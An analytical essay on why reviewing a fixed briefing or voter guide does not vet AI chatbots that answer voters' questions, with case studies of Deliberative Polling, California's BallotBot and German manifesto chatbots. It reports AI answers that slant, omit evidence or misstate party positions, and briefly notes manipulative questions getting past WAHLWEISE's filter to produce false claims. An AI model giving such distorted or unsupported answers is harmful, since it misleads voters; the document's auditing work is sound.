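# Why vetting a fixed briefing document does not vet an AI adviser that answers questions

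## How briefing documents are vetted, and what changes when an AI answers questions

Citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and official voter guides rely on a briefing document, a fixed text that gives every participant the same facts and arguments before a discussion or vote. Its authority comes from vetting, in which people with opposing interests or relevant expertise review the text and can demand changes before participants see it. An AI adviser is a conversational language model that answers participants' own questions about the decision they face. It writes a new answer for each person, so nobody has checked most of its answers before participants read them.

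The problem is easy to miss because whoever runs such an adviser can truthfully report that experts reviewed its source material. Deliberative Polling is probably the best example for judging how useful that review is once a model starts rewriting the material, because it relies heavily on vetting and its organizers have documented the process fairly well.

### Deliberative Polling step by step

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s. A deliberative poll is one form of mini-public, a group of citizens who are chosen by lot or to mirror the population, and who study and discuss a public question. An ordinary poll records people's views when most of them have thought little about the subject. In *Deliberative polling*, Fishkin and Luskin (2007) describe a deliberative poll as a survey of a random sample before and after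 it has deliberated, which gives a picture of what the public would think if it knew more and had talked to a wider variety of people.

An event called America in One Room shows the sequence. In September 2019 it brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. According to *America in One Room*, an account by NORC, the survey organization that recruited the sample, participants answered a questionnaire before seeing or discussing anything from the project. Then they read printed materials with arguments for and against each proposal. They talked in randomly assigned small groups led by moderators, and each group agreed on questions to put to experts in sessions with all the groups present. At the end they answered the same questionnaire again. A control group answered the questionnaire both times but did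 not deliberate, so the analysts could compare the changes in the two groups.

The result of a deliberative poll is the difference between two rounds of individual answers, and nobody asks the participants to agree with one another. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses these polls as a yardstick for AI's influence on people's views.

The moderators' restraint makes the briefing more important. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) summarizes the guidelines for in-person events, under which moderators keep their opinions to themselves, add no outside information, and do not even correct false statements. If a participant misremembers the size of a budget, the moderator will not correct the error, but the other members of the group can check the claim against the briefing booklet. Until the plenary session, the booklet is the only source of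 facts in the room that the organizers endorse.

The briefing booklet for America in One Room ran to 60 pages, according to *America in One Room*, a page by Helena, the nonprofit that helped organize the event. Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), an entry in an online catalog of such exercises, records that policy experts from both parties and an advisory committee prepared and vetted the booklet. It averaged little more than a page for each of the 47 proposals, short enough for a Republican and a Democratic reviewer to argue over every line.

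Participants seem to value these texts. After a second America in One Room, held online in 2021 on climate and energy, 83 percent said that the briefing materials had helped to clarify their positions, and 77 percent said the same of the plenary sessions, according to figures that Stanford University gave in reply to a webinar audience. Among Democrats, the scores were 88 percent for the materials and 87 for the plenaries. Among Republicans, they were 80 and 67, although the panels included representatives of the oil and gas industry. This fits the idea that people on both sides trust a text reviewed by rival experts more readily than they trust live speakers. The evidence is thin, though, because the question was about usefulness, and readers would not notice if the reviewers had left out an argument.

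### What the reviewers of Meta's 2023 forum had in front of them

In October 2023 Meta used the same method to ask the public how AI chatbots should behave. Working with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team, it held an online Community Forum with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with each country deliberating separately. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that a "distinguished Advisory Committee" vetted the briefing materials and provided many of the experts for the plenary sessions.

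NBC News Clone's *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, a reworked copy of an NBC News story, noted that the committee's members and the experts they chose were not named. This is a weakness, because review by rivals reassures outsiders only if they can see that the reviewers were rivals. Here, readers have to take the word "distinguished" on trust.

A later forum, held in November 2025 on AI agents, did better. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, an announcement from the center that houses the lab, names the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions among the reviewers. Some of those reviewers also sat on the expert panels. At both events, some of the people who checked the text also answered questions about it or chose who would, so a blind spot in the committee could affect both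 the text and the answers.

The 2023 reviewers had a manageable amount of material to vet. Democracy Technologies, a news outlet that observed the forum, describes a 50-page information pack on the purpose of the event, the basics of how chatbots work and the topics for discussion. The agenda had 38 policy proposals, each with background material and a list of pros and cons. Related proposals were listed together. On predictability, for example, participants considered whether informational chatbots should prioritize consistent answers, whether entertainment chatbots should prioritize edgy ones, and whether users should be able to control the setting.

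The arguments stayed in view during the discussion. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Stanford platform now shows the current proposal and its pros and cons beside the video, and a click opens the full table. The organizers decide the order of the arguments and which ones show without a click, so a thorough review has to cover the layout as well as the text. The software also prompts people who have been silent for a while, typically three minutes, and some prompts quote the argument the group has discussed least.

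That last function uses AI but leaves the vetting intact, because the system tracks the conversation and then picks an argument that reviewers have already approved, without writing any of its own. Gelauff and colleagues also see a use for generative AI in drafting agendas that human experts then vet. An AI can write the first draft of a briefing, as long as the draft exists early enough for someone to object to it.

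The groups controlled what the experts had to answer. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Beyond Polarization* that participants in the 2023 forum drafted, edited and ranked questions for the panel. The routine that Gelauff and colleagues set out takes fifteen minutes. Everyone submits one question. The members rank the list, and the software combines their rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person places it. The group then works down from the top, suggesting improvements that each question's author can adopt. In the closing minutes the members rank the questions twice and select one each time, so they can avoid sending the panel two versions of the same question.

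These questions cannot all have reached the experts. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports 166 small groups, or about forty per country. At two questions per group, the experts would have to answer about eighty in a single plenary. The platform now includes a tool that reduces the submissions to a representative set, either by selecting some of them or by having AI write one question to represent several.

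Democracy Technologies reports that Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford, before the committee's review. Reviewers can balance the two columns under a proposal without having any say in which proposals are on the agenda. Even successful vetting is limited, so an AI adviser should not have to meet a standard that no booklet has met.

### What reviewers can do with a fixed text

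Still, the procedure does achieve something, and it does so because of some rather plain facts about the object under review.

A briefing document is finite, so a reviewer can read all of it. This matters most for detecting slant, a lean towards one side through selection, emphasis or wording, which may exist even when every statement is true. Checking sentences one at a time will not reveal it. The reviewer has to read the whole document to notice, for example, that the drawbacks of one option get two paragraphs while those of the other get half a sentence.

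A briefing document is finished before anyone uses it. If an industry representative and an environmental campaigner dispute a figure on page 12, they can settle the matter or print both figures, and every participant will read the corrected page. If they objected a week later, after participants had read the document, it would be too late to change what those participants had read.

A fixed briefing also gives every participant the same information. Meta says its forum materials are meant to give participants equal access to baseline knowledge, whatever their background. A shared baseline is the core information that every participant receives in the same form, whatever else each one asks. It gives a group common ground to argue from, and it lets organizers measure learning because they know what information people received. Chang and colleagues asked five knowledge questions before and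 after the 2023 forum, all of them answerable from the briefing. On what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", correct answers rose from 34.0 to 49.6 percent in the United States and from 39.5 to 60.0 percent in Germany. If each participant had read a different set of explanations, nobody could have told whether a wrong answer reflected poor attention or a poor explanation.

Finally, anyone who suspects that the booklet pushed voters towards an opinion can inspect the text afterwards. Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room* has a section for the briefing materials next to the results, and the center has also published the list of expert panelists. Others can run the exercise again with the same input. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, did a version of this seven years later, testing whether language models playing voters change their views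 as the real voters had. They chose deliberative polling partly because its briefing materials are "textual and self-contained".

### What a chat takes away

The obvious difference is volume. Suppose each of the 1,545 participants in the Meta forum had asked an AI adviser five questions and received 150-word answers. That makes 7,725 answers and nearly 1.2 million words, or about 2,900 pages at 400 words a page, compared with 50 pages in the information pack. More reviewers would help with the length, but they could not vet the answers in advance, because none would exist on the morning of the event.

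Reviewers also have to check each conversation for slant, because each participant gets a private briefing made up of the answers to their own questions. The 7,725 answers might be balanced overall while hundreds of individual conversations lean one way or the other.

With personalization, people no longer all get the same information. Personalization here means any variation in answers caused by who is asking, how they ask or what they said before, so it doesn't require a stored profile. For example, one of the forum's topics is whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with chatbots. One person might ask, "Won't this make people lonely?" Another might ask how it could help people who are isolated. An adviser can answer both questions accurately and helpfully and still leave the first person with only the cons and the second with only the pros.

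After deliberating, about three quarters of the 2023 participants in every country agreed that chatbots intended primarily for information should prioritize consistent and predictable responses. Majorities of 57 to 65 percent favored standardized responses that do not rely on user data. But majorities also supported personalization based on users' online activity if the user gives permission, from 58 percent in Germany to 83 percent in Brazil. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that such findings shaped the company's decisions about what its chatbots may remember. People can reasonably want both, since a tool that knows their habits is convenient for most purposes, but a briefing before a collective decision is one of the few where personalization gets in the way.

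Run-to-run variation, which means that the same system gives different answers to an identical question, makes inspection less reliable. A reviewer who approves an answer on Monday has approved only that answer, and a participant who types the same question on Saturday may get a different one. For the same reason, a critic cannot find out later what the participant read by asking again. Organizers should keep transcripts, subject to the participants' privacy, so that there is a record of the answers. Transcripts also allow sampling review, which means checking some of the answers to infer the quality of the rest, but this happens only after participants have read them.

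Organizers can instead vet what goes into the adviser. They can give it a fixed corpus, a closed set of approved documents from which it must answer. This is usually done through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a question and a language model writes the answer from them. A fixed corpus limits what can go wrong, perhaps by a lot. But the participant reads the model's answer, not the passages the reviewers approved. The answer's fidelity is the degree to which it says what the corpus says, without additions, reversals or distortions. Participants may also ask out-of-corpus questions, which the approved documents do not answer. The adviser must then either leave the question unanswered or go beyond the vetted material.

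### The experts on the stage were never vetted either

Defenders of AI advisers can fairly reply that deliberative polls already include unchecked material by design. The experts in a plenary session speak off the cuff, and no committee has approved what they say. Meta's description of its forums lists "presenting novel tradeoffs" among the panelists' duties, along with correcting misinformation from the group discussions. Defenders can argue that if organizers accept unchecked answers from six panelists, they should also accept them from a language model, which may well know more than any of the six.

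Advance review never did cover everything that participants heard, but the comparison leaves out other safeguards, which operate while the expert is speaking and just afterwards.

First, the experts compete. Fishkin described the 2023 panels as "panels of competing experts", and rivals can correct an answer in real time, which a committee cannot. If an energy analyst overstates the cost of wind power, someone on the same panel knows the subject, holds the opposite view and has good reason to object. The correction then reaches the same people who heard the mistake. This depends on the rivalry being genuine. An outsider can see where some of the disagreement would come from on the 2021 climate panels, which included oil and gas representatives, but not at the 2023 forum, where the experts were unnamed.

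Perhaps ten people of differing opinions also review each question before it reaches the panel, ranking it and suggesting changes to the wording. A loaded question can survive that, but it has to get past the people it is loaded against. Everyone hears the panel's reply at once, so it becomes part of the shared baseline. If someone back in the small group wrongly claims that the expert called a proposal unworkable, the others can correct them because they heard her answer too.

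A private chat has none of this. The participant asks alone, in their own words, and no opponent contests the answer and no other participant hears it. Telling the model to present both sides improves the answer, but the same model then makes both cases, and nobody with a stake in the weaker one is there to object. If the answer is wrong, the participant carries it into a discussion where the moderator will not correct it. The other members cannot easily correct it either, because each of them received a different answer.

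When the organizers provide an AI adviser along with the booklet, participants who have just read the booklet will reasonably assume that the same reviewers vouch for the adviser's answers. This makes the adviser different from the private sources people have always had. Fishkin and Luskin count the learning and talking that participants do at home, between the first interview and the weekend, as part of the effect they measure. No committee checks what a relative says about immigration, but participants know whose opinion it is.

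## A voter guide turned into a chatbot: BallotBot in California

In October 2024, some Californians tried BallotBot, a chatbot that answered questions about that November's ballot measures from the state's official voter guide. Any voter can challenge the guide's text in court before the state prints it. *BallotBot*, a paper by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, compares the chatbot with the guide in a randomized experiment. The study shows what voters gain from a chatbot that answers from a vetted text and, with some extra digging, how much of the vetting carries over to the chatbot's answers.

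### How California checks its guide

The 2024 guide had 144 pages, with four or five on each measure. An entry contains a summary by the Attorney General, an impartial analysis by the Legislative Analyst's Office (the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser), and arguments from supporters and opponents, with a rebuttal from each side.

No official certifies that the arguments in California's voter guide are true. The California Secretary of State's *Raises Minimum Wage. Initiative Statute* includes arguments about Proposition 32, which would have raised the state minimum wage to $18 an hour. They end with a notice that they are the authors' opinions and that no official agency has checked their accuracy. Checking is left to opponents and the courts. Under section 9092 of the California Elections Code, the Secretary of State must open the text to public inspection at least 20 days before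 sending it to the State Printer. Any elector can then ask a court in Sacramento to amend or delete part of it. The court can order a change only if there is "clear and convincing proof" that the passage is false, misleading or against the rules for the guide, and if the order will not substantially interfere with printing. For the November 2026 election, the inspection period ran from July 21 to August 10, according to the California Secretary of State (2026).

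People do use this right. In August 2020 a judge found some arguments against a property tax measure "false or misleading", the Associated Press reported in *Judge orders changes to voter guide for property tax measure* (2020). The television station KERO, which ran the story under the same headline, reported that the judge removed a claim that the measure would let the legislature raise property taxes on homeowners.

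Challenges also fail, as did a recent one over a fine distinction in the title and label of Proposition 39. The measure, on the ballot in November 2026, would require voters to prove their identity. According to the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2026), the Attorney General certified the title and label on July 3. Both begin by stating that the measure prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification. The measure's backers went to court, arguing that it would not stop anyone from submitting a ballot, only stop officials from counting it. Democracy Docket's *California court shuts down GOP bid to sanitize anti-voting measure* reports that the judge rejected the challenge in August. A chatbot that paraphrases the guide makes such wording choices again in every answer, and no court reviews them.

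Errors can get through the procedure. Opponents of Proposition 32 wrote in their ballot argument that the independent analysis "in this same ballot pamphlet" put the likely cost to state and local governments at billions of dollars a year. That analysis, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 32* (2024), actually estimated that those costs could go up or down, probably by no more than the high hundreds of millions. But a voter holding the guide could turn to the analysis and see the discrepancy.

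Mistakes found after printing can also be corrected, though this costs money. In September 2025 the California Secretary of State announced that a map on page 11 of that year's guide labeled a proposed congressional district with the wrong number. Everyone had the same wrong map, so the office could send a correction postcard to voter households.

### From the guide to an answer

Ash and colleagues built three versions of BallotBot, one for each measure they studied. All three used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on Microsoft's cloud service. The researchers describe the system as retrieval-augmented generation but give few details. It was probably Microsoft's ready-made system for chatting with documents, and Microsoft has documented how that works. When BallotBot had no answer, it displayed a stock sentence about the requested information not being available in the retrieved data. Briggs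 (2024), in *Rate Limited Exceeded Azure OpenAI Standard*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, quotes the same sentence from Microsoft's system.

Software prepares the documents once, before anyone asks a question. By default, it splits them into passages of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps 750 words, and builds a searchable index of the passages. It can also convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a question about "rent caps" will match a paragraph on "rent control". The index contains only approved text, but the page layout is lost, so a passage might contain one side's argument without the other side's rebuttal, or without the notice that nobody checked the argument.

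When a voter types a question, a language model reads it together with the earlier conversation and writes several search queries. The software finds matching passages, discards those below a similarity threshold, ranks the rest and keeps five by default. The passages keep the guide's wording, but the people who checked the guide for balance never saw this selection. That may not have mattered much for BallotBot, because five passages could hold most or all of a four- or five-page entry.

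Next, the software assembles a prompt from the chosen passages, the question, the conversation so far and the operator's instructions. The prompt still contains the guide's own sentences. The model then writes an answer, which people read instead of the approved text.

Operators can instruct the model to stay within the documents, but they cannot guarantee that it will. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting and best practices for Azure OpenAI On Your Data (classic)* warns that the setting for this "isn't a hard switch" and only encourages the model to stay restricted. On a companion page, Microsoft describes an operator's written instructions as "only guidance" and tells developers to expect different answers to the same question at different points in a conversation, because earlier messages are part of the prompt. Ash and colleagues write that their design ensures answers "derived directly and accurately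 from the Voter Guide". That is better read as the design's aim, and each system has to be checked to see whether it achieves it. German voting-advice chatbots that drew on party manifestos sometimes gave answers that did not meet that standard.

### One conversation, compared with the guide

The study's appendix includes a sample conversation about Proposition 32, which allows a small check of BallotBot's answers. The user asks what the measure is about, then what the controversies are, then whether lawmakers have considered the job losses. The three answers look fine at first because they are clear and polite and include both sides.

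BallotBot opens its first answer by describing Proposition 32, which it says is designed to help about 2 million Californians who earn less than $18 an hour, many of them heads of households with children. Those details come from the supporters' argument, which the guide prints under the heading "Argument in favor", on a page with a warning that nobody has checked it. In the chat, they appear before BallotBot turns to what "supporters argue", so a reader has no reason to doubt that they are neutral background.

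In the second answer, BallotBot lists two arguments for the measure and three against, including the opponents' claim that it could cost state and local governments billions a year. The answer leaves out the Legislative Analyst's much lower estimate. The model very likely had that estimate in its prompt, since the answer uses neighboring lines about prices, profits and jobs from the analysis. A guide reader can catch the opponents' mistake by turning a page, but a BallotBot user would have to suspect it and ask about it.

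The third answer begins with "Yes" and ends with the claim that lawmakers and analysts have included job losses in their discussions and analyses. The analysts did, but neither the Legislative Analyst's text nor the published arguments describe lawmakers considering the job losses from Proposition 32. The closest passage is the opponents' remark that "leaders across California" who used to support minimum wage increases have asked to slow them down. The user's question assumed there was something to find out about lawmakers, and the model answered as if that were true. A faithful answer would have given the analysts' estimate and added that the guide doesn't cover what lawmakers thought.

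Three answers are too few to estimate an error rate, and they came from a small, inexpensive model whose abilities were modest even in 2024. Current models would probably do better. Still, a campaign lawyer would have had grounds to object to any of these passages in the printed guide, and the researchers chose this conversation to illustrate the system working normally.

### What the experiment measured

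The researchers recruited 1,463 California voters through Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants. They randomly assigned each voter to Proposition 32, Proposition 33 on rent control, or Proposition 36 on penalties for drug and theft crimes. Within each of these groups, they randomly assigned voters to use either BallotBot or the guide's entry as a web page.

Participants then took a five-question multiple-choice quiz with their assigned source open in the same window, earning 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers on the first page or two of the entry. The other three required reading further, into the analysis or the arguments.

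On the harder questions, guide readers answered 75.7 percent correctly. BallotBot users scored 13.7 percentage points higher, which cut the error rate by more than half, and they were about seven seconds faster per question. On the basic questions, BallotBot did not improve accuracy, and its users took slightly longer.

Some of the gain reflects how well the tool suited the task. More than a third of the messages that BallotBot users sent (2,376 of 6,805) were quiz questions they had pasted in, which a voter at home would not have. Another test was closer to a voter's situation. At the start, the researchers asked all participants to write down questions that would help them decide how to vote, and participants later looked for the answers. BallotBot users spent 80 percent longer searching than guide readers did, which the researchers interpret as greater engagement, but about 73 percent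 of each group reported finding an answer.

Overconfidence, which here means being sure of a wrong answer, also fell by about half on the harder questions. Ash and colleagues present this as an improvement in people's judgment of their own performance, but it may only reflect that people made fewer mistakes. Errors fell by about the same proportion as overconfidence, so BallotBot users may have been just as sure of themselves when they were wrong.

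None of this lasted. A week later, 1,169 of the participants took another quiz without their source, and the two groups scored the same. BallotBot users who had gone back to the chatbot in the meantime knew more facts than those who hadn't, while guide readers who had gone back to the guide gave better reasons for their voting intentions than those who hadn't. This could just reflect who chose to go back, but it hints that people learn different things from looking up answers than from reading a whole argument.

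The researchers found no clear effect on how people voted. BallotBot users were 1.0 points more likely to report voting yes on Proposition 32, 8.6 points more likely on Proposition 33 and 9.0 points more likely on Proposition 36. With between 218 and 262 voters per measure, none of these differences is distinguishable from chance, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out large effects, so they offer limited reassurance about slant. For Proposition 32, which lost with 49 percent of the vote, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 10 points towards no to about 12 points towards yes.

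### Did anyone check the answers?

Ash and colleagues don't report checking whether BallotBot's answers were faithful to the voter guide or slanted. They logged how many answers it gave, how long these were, and how often it failed to answer. Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2024) registered four main outcomes for the trial: quiz scores, time per question, turnout, and the payment people wanted for answering one more question. Two human annotators worked on the study, but they read a sample of 90 explanations that participants had written about their votes, to check a language model's grading of them.

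The quiz results are indirect evidence that BallotBot conveyed the guide accurately. Its users outscored people who had the guide in front of them, which would have been very unlikely if BallotBot had regularly garbled it. This evidence covers only the 36 questions in the researchers' pool, all of which the guide answers.

The quiz does not measure slant, and one of its questions rewards it. The question asks how the minimum wage under Proposition 32 affects smaller businesses and local communities. The answer key accepts the supporters' argument that it will benefit local economies by boosting spending and job creation, and rejects the opponents' argument that it will hurt smaller businesses by raising costs. A user who heard only the supporters' case from the chatbot, and answered accordingly, would have earned 20 cents for a correct answer.

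BallotBot returned its stock apology 746 times, in response to 11 percent of messages. The researchers say this often happened because the guide lacked the relevant information. Where that was the reason, declining to answer was right. But Microsoft lists the same apology as a common problem when the documents do contain the information and the system fails to find it. Telling the two cases apart would require comparing those exchanges with the guide.

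BallotBot's 732 users received about nine answers each, at about 96 words an answer, so a full review would have covered roughly 6,600 answers (the exact count is 6,805) and 630,000 words. If a reviewer took two minutes to read each answer and find the matching passage in the guide, the job would take about 220 hours, or five and a half weeks of full-time work. Vetting by rivals would require at least two such reviewers. The guide's entries on the same three measures come to between 12 and 15 pages, which either campaign could read in a morning.

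A research project can spend 220 hours on review, and checking a sample of the answers would have taken far less time. But a public service would have far more answers to review. About 11.8 million people voted on Proposition 32. If one in a hundred of them had asked BallotBot nine questions, it would have given more than a million answers about that measure alone, and one reviewer would need about 35,500 hours, or about 17 working years, to check them. Ordinary voters might ask fewer questions than people completing a paid quiz, but even a third of that total would be too many to review.

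### Users' ratings are not a check of neutrality

Voters may still be better off with such tools, since vetting a printed guide doesn't help people who don't read it. In Ash and colleagues' sample, 89 percent of people reported receiving the guide, but only 54 percent of those said they usually or always read it.

Many voters are also turning to chatbots that have no vetted source. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for strategic advice on the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys that found 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. A chatbot that mostly keeps to an official guide looks like an improvement over one with no vetted source.

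The Stanford page also describes an AI voter guide that a team there built and tested during the 2024 campaign. It drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American elections, and was tested with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. A comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred. The guide's users reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and they chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely. They also rated the guide as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased.

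These ratings measure trust, which matters because people won't use a guide they distrust, but they are poor evidence that the guide was neutral. Like the readers of a briefing booklet, its users were unlikely to notice what had been left out. BallotBot's answer about the controversies over Proposition 32 had a heading for each side and a tidy summary. Most users would probably have called it unbiased, and the missing cost estimate would not have lowered their rating. An answer that leans the reader's own way may well seem balanced too. If the Stanford guide did change which candidates people chose, as the closer match suggests, the even-handedness of its answers matters even more. An abstract of the study, *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy and affects voting intentions* (2026), itself stresses the need for independent evaluation.

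The team's next project, with the nonprofit VoteMate, partly addresses that. VoteMate's AI assistant answers questions alongside a voter's actual ballot. Besides testing whether the assistant helps people make informed decisions, the researchers plan a separate audit that compares it with leading general-purpose models on accuracy, neutrality and the kinds of election questions each will answer. The audit would examine the answers themselves, which the quiz and the users' ratings could not do.

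VoteMate draws on different sources, including Ballotpedia, Congress.gov, ballot data from the nonprofit Democracy Works, and others that Stanford Impact Labs describes as trusted, verified and nonpartisan. These sources may be excellent, but Stanford Impact Labs mentions no stage at which rival campaigns can object to the text. In California, the false claim about homeowners' taxes was removed from the guide because a rival objected.

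## Answers that departed from party manifestos: German voting-advice chatbots

BallotBot's makers did not report comparing its answers with the voter guide. In February 2025, shortly before a German federal election, researchers at TU Dortmund University made a similar comparison for two chatbots, wahl.chat and WAHLWEISE, whose developers had built them to answer from the parties' manifestos. The researchers checked the positions the chatbots attributed to the parties against the positions the parties themselves had stated. A quarter of wahl.chat's answers and more than half of WAHLWEISE's didn't match. Those figures combine several kinds of failure and include some answers that were arguably right.

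### Parties that answer for themselves

The comparison was possible because Germany already had the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire that the Federal Agency for Civic Education has offered before major elections since 2002. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral on 38 statements, and the tool ranks the parties by how closely their answers match the user's. People used it around 26 million times before the 2025 election.

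According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, a group of 10 to 25 mostly young people, working with political scientists, statisticians and other specialists, drafts about 100 statements based on the manifestos and cuts them to about 80. The parties then give their positions, which their leaders must authorize. After that, the team chooses the final 38, dropping statements on which the parties' answers are too alike. A party can add a short justification, which users can read alongside its answer.

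Each party controls what voters read about its own position, and every voter reads the same thing. This isn't quite vetting by rivals, since no party reviews another party's answers. The fixed format also means that someone who wants to know what the Greens would do about rural bus services will learn nothing unless one of the 38 statements covers it. Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, add that such questionnaires tend to use difficult terms and to attract people who are already educated and interested in politics. In September 2026, as undecided voters in two state elections were turning to the Wahl-O-Mat again, Euronews' *Millionen nutzen Wahl-O-Mat* (2026) reported complaints from its critics in Germany.

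The developers of the two chatbots wanted voters to be able to ask about anything. Five students from Munich and Cambridge built wahl.chat. According to *wahl.chat*, an article by the Technical University of Munich, they had a concept within a week and a working prototype after a month, and more than 150,000 people later used the tool. The tool retrieved passages from the manifestos, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the answer. It also used the AI search engine Perplexity to find news sources and assess whether a promise was realistic, so its source material was never entirely fixed.

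AIUI, a company in Thuringia, launched WAHLWEISE before three state elections in 2024. It worked in much the same way, using Meta's Llama 3. heise online's *Electorally* reports that the team went through sixty to seventy versions of its instructions to the model. The developers also replaced the parties' names with aliases so that the model could not treat a passage differently because of who wrote it. The aliases are a sensible precaution against slant, but they don't ensure that the answer matches the passage.

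### What the Dortmund team measured

Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools*, asked both chatbots where five parties stood on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements: the center-left SPD, the Greens and the free-market FDP, which had made up the outgoing coalition, plus the center-right CDU and the right-wing AfD. They asked in one wording whether the party was neutral towards the statement, in favor of it or opposed to it, and in another only whether the party agreed or not, for a total of 380 questions per chatbot.

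For wahl.chat, the mismatches ranged from 21 percent of answers about the AfD to 32 percent of answers about the Greens. In 21 answers, or 5.5 percent of cases, the chatbot gave the opposite of the party's position. Because only three positions were available, every other mismatch must have had "neutral" on one side, and these made up nearly four fifths of all mismatches. The Wahl-O-Mat's scoring treats such a mismatch as half as large as a reversal.

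WAHLWEISE matched the parties' own answers 46 percent of the time. Picking one of the three positions at random would match them about 33 percent of the time.

Much of WAHLWEISE's trouble came from how the researchers worded their questions. In 99 of 190 combinations of party and statement, the chatbot presented the party as neutral or in favor when the question offered a neutral option, and as opposed when it did not. None shifted in the other direction. Dormuth and colleagues accept that their wording partly explains this, and it may explain more than they allow. The question without a neutral option asks whether the party agrees "oder nicht" ("or not"). "No" is a defensible answer if the party has never mentioned the subject, because it does not agree with the statement, but a voter will take it to mean that the party opposes the idea.

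The chatbot wahl.chat did best on the AfD and worst on the Greens, the opposite of what we would expect if the political leanings of the underlying models had simply carried over. When the researchers pressed GPT-4o to take sides on the same statements, its answers agreed about 80 percent with the Left Party and the Greens, and 27 percent with the AfD. Outright reversals were more common for the FDP and the CDU, with six each, but that is a small number, and about a third of those twelve seem to come from a single statement about heating.

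Dormuth and colleagues also found that manipulative questions could get past WAHLWEISE's filter and produce false claims about parties.

### Gas boilers and the FDP

The heating statement was that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, such as gas or oil. The FDP and the CDU agreed with it, but wahl.chat gave the opposite answer for each party under both wordings.

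The answer about the FDP shows how this happened. The chatbot first listed three things the party supports: innovative and climate-friendly heating, openness to different technologies, and market instruments such as carbon certificate trading. It then inferred from these that the FDP "could be opposed" to heating with fossil fuels alone. In response to the second wording, it gave the same text with "No" in front.

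The chatbot's premises were sound. The FDP used much the same language in its replies to questions on climate policy, published by the conservation group NABU (2025). The party said it relied on carbon trading, and that fossil fuels therefore had no endless future in heating. But it also wanted openness to technology "instead of bans", with everyone free to decide how to save carbon. On that view, a household may install a gas boiler, though the rising price of carbon will eventually discourage people from doing so. The chatbot confused what the FDP wants to encourage with what it would permit, and its answer never mentioned the word "allowed", which is central to the Wahl-O-Mat statement.

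Retrieval seems to have found passages on the right subject, but the ones in the answer do not cover whether fossil heating should stay legal, and the model guessed the FDP's position from that omission. The first time, it hedged the guess with "could", but few readers will give that much weight two sentences after a flat "No". A faithful answer would have reported the FDP's preference for carbon prices and either stopped there or added that the passages did not settle the question.

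wahl.chat's published guidelines already required answers to rest on relevant statements in the manifesto excerpts. The heating answer arguably complied, since every sentence but the last rested on one. An instruction to use sources does not tell a model how far it may reason from them, and the people who write such instructions should probably spell that out.

### Facial recognition and the AfD

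Another statement was that the federal police should be allowed to use automated facial recognition at train stations. When asked whether the AfD was neutral, in favor or opposed, wahl.chat answered that the party rejects this because it wants full transparency towards citizens and surveillance kept to the necessary minimum. When asked whether the AfD agreed or not, it answered that the party wants the latest search technology and electronic surveillance for the federal police, which "could include" facial recognition.

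Dormuth and colleagues do not give the AfD's own answer, but at most one of the two answers can match it. Yet both may be faithful to something in the manifesto, since a party can want both less surveillance of ordinary citizens and better equipment for the police. Someone leafing through the manifesto would come across both passages and see that the party's position on station cameras was at least debatable. Each wording of the question seems to have led the software to only one passage, and the software presented that passage as the party's view.

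At least one answer therefore rested on the wrong passage, which came from the manifesto but dealt with a related subject. A reviewer who had approved both passages would have had no reason to object to either. Because the chatbot was sensitive to wording, two voters with the same question would have come away with opposite beliefs about the same party.

The example does not prove that the wording caused the contradiction. wahl.chat also changed its answer to an identical question within two days, so the contradiction could be due to chance. Repeating each wording many times would show whether wording or chance was the cause. Dormuth and colleagues write that they ran most of their chatbot tests five times, but the university's figure of nearly 400 checks per tool fits a single run of each question.

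WAHLWEISE provided a plainer case of a missing passage. The manifesto of the SPD, the chancellor's party, explicitly supports continued military aid to Ukraine, which was one of the main issues of the election. Under one wording, the chatbot answered that the party had no clear position, and under the other, that the SPD did not agree with continuing the aid, on the grounds that there was no direct mention of it. The software had evidently failed to find the sentence, and the model then treated the failed search as evidence of the party's position.

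These failures need different repairs. Better search would have found the SPD's sentence on Ukraine, but it might not have fixed the FDP answer, where the model needed to stop reasoning sooner. Sensitivity to wording is harder to spot because any single answer can look fine. To find it, the developers would have to ask the same question in several ways before launch and compare the answers.

### Did the manifestos contain the answers?

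An important weakness of the study is that it compares the chatbots' answers with what the parties told the Wahl-O-Mat, while the chatbots worked from the manifestos. A manifesto may not contain the position a party later gave, and in that case the mismatch comes from the manifesto, and a model could have avoided it only by guessing.

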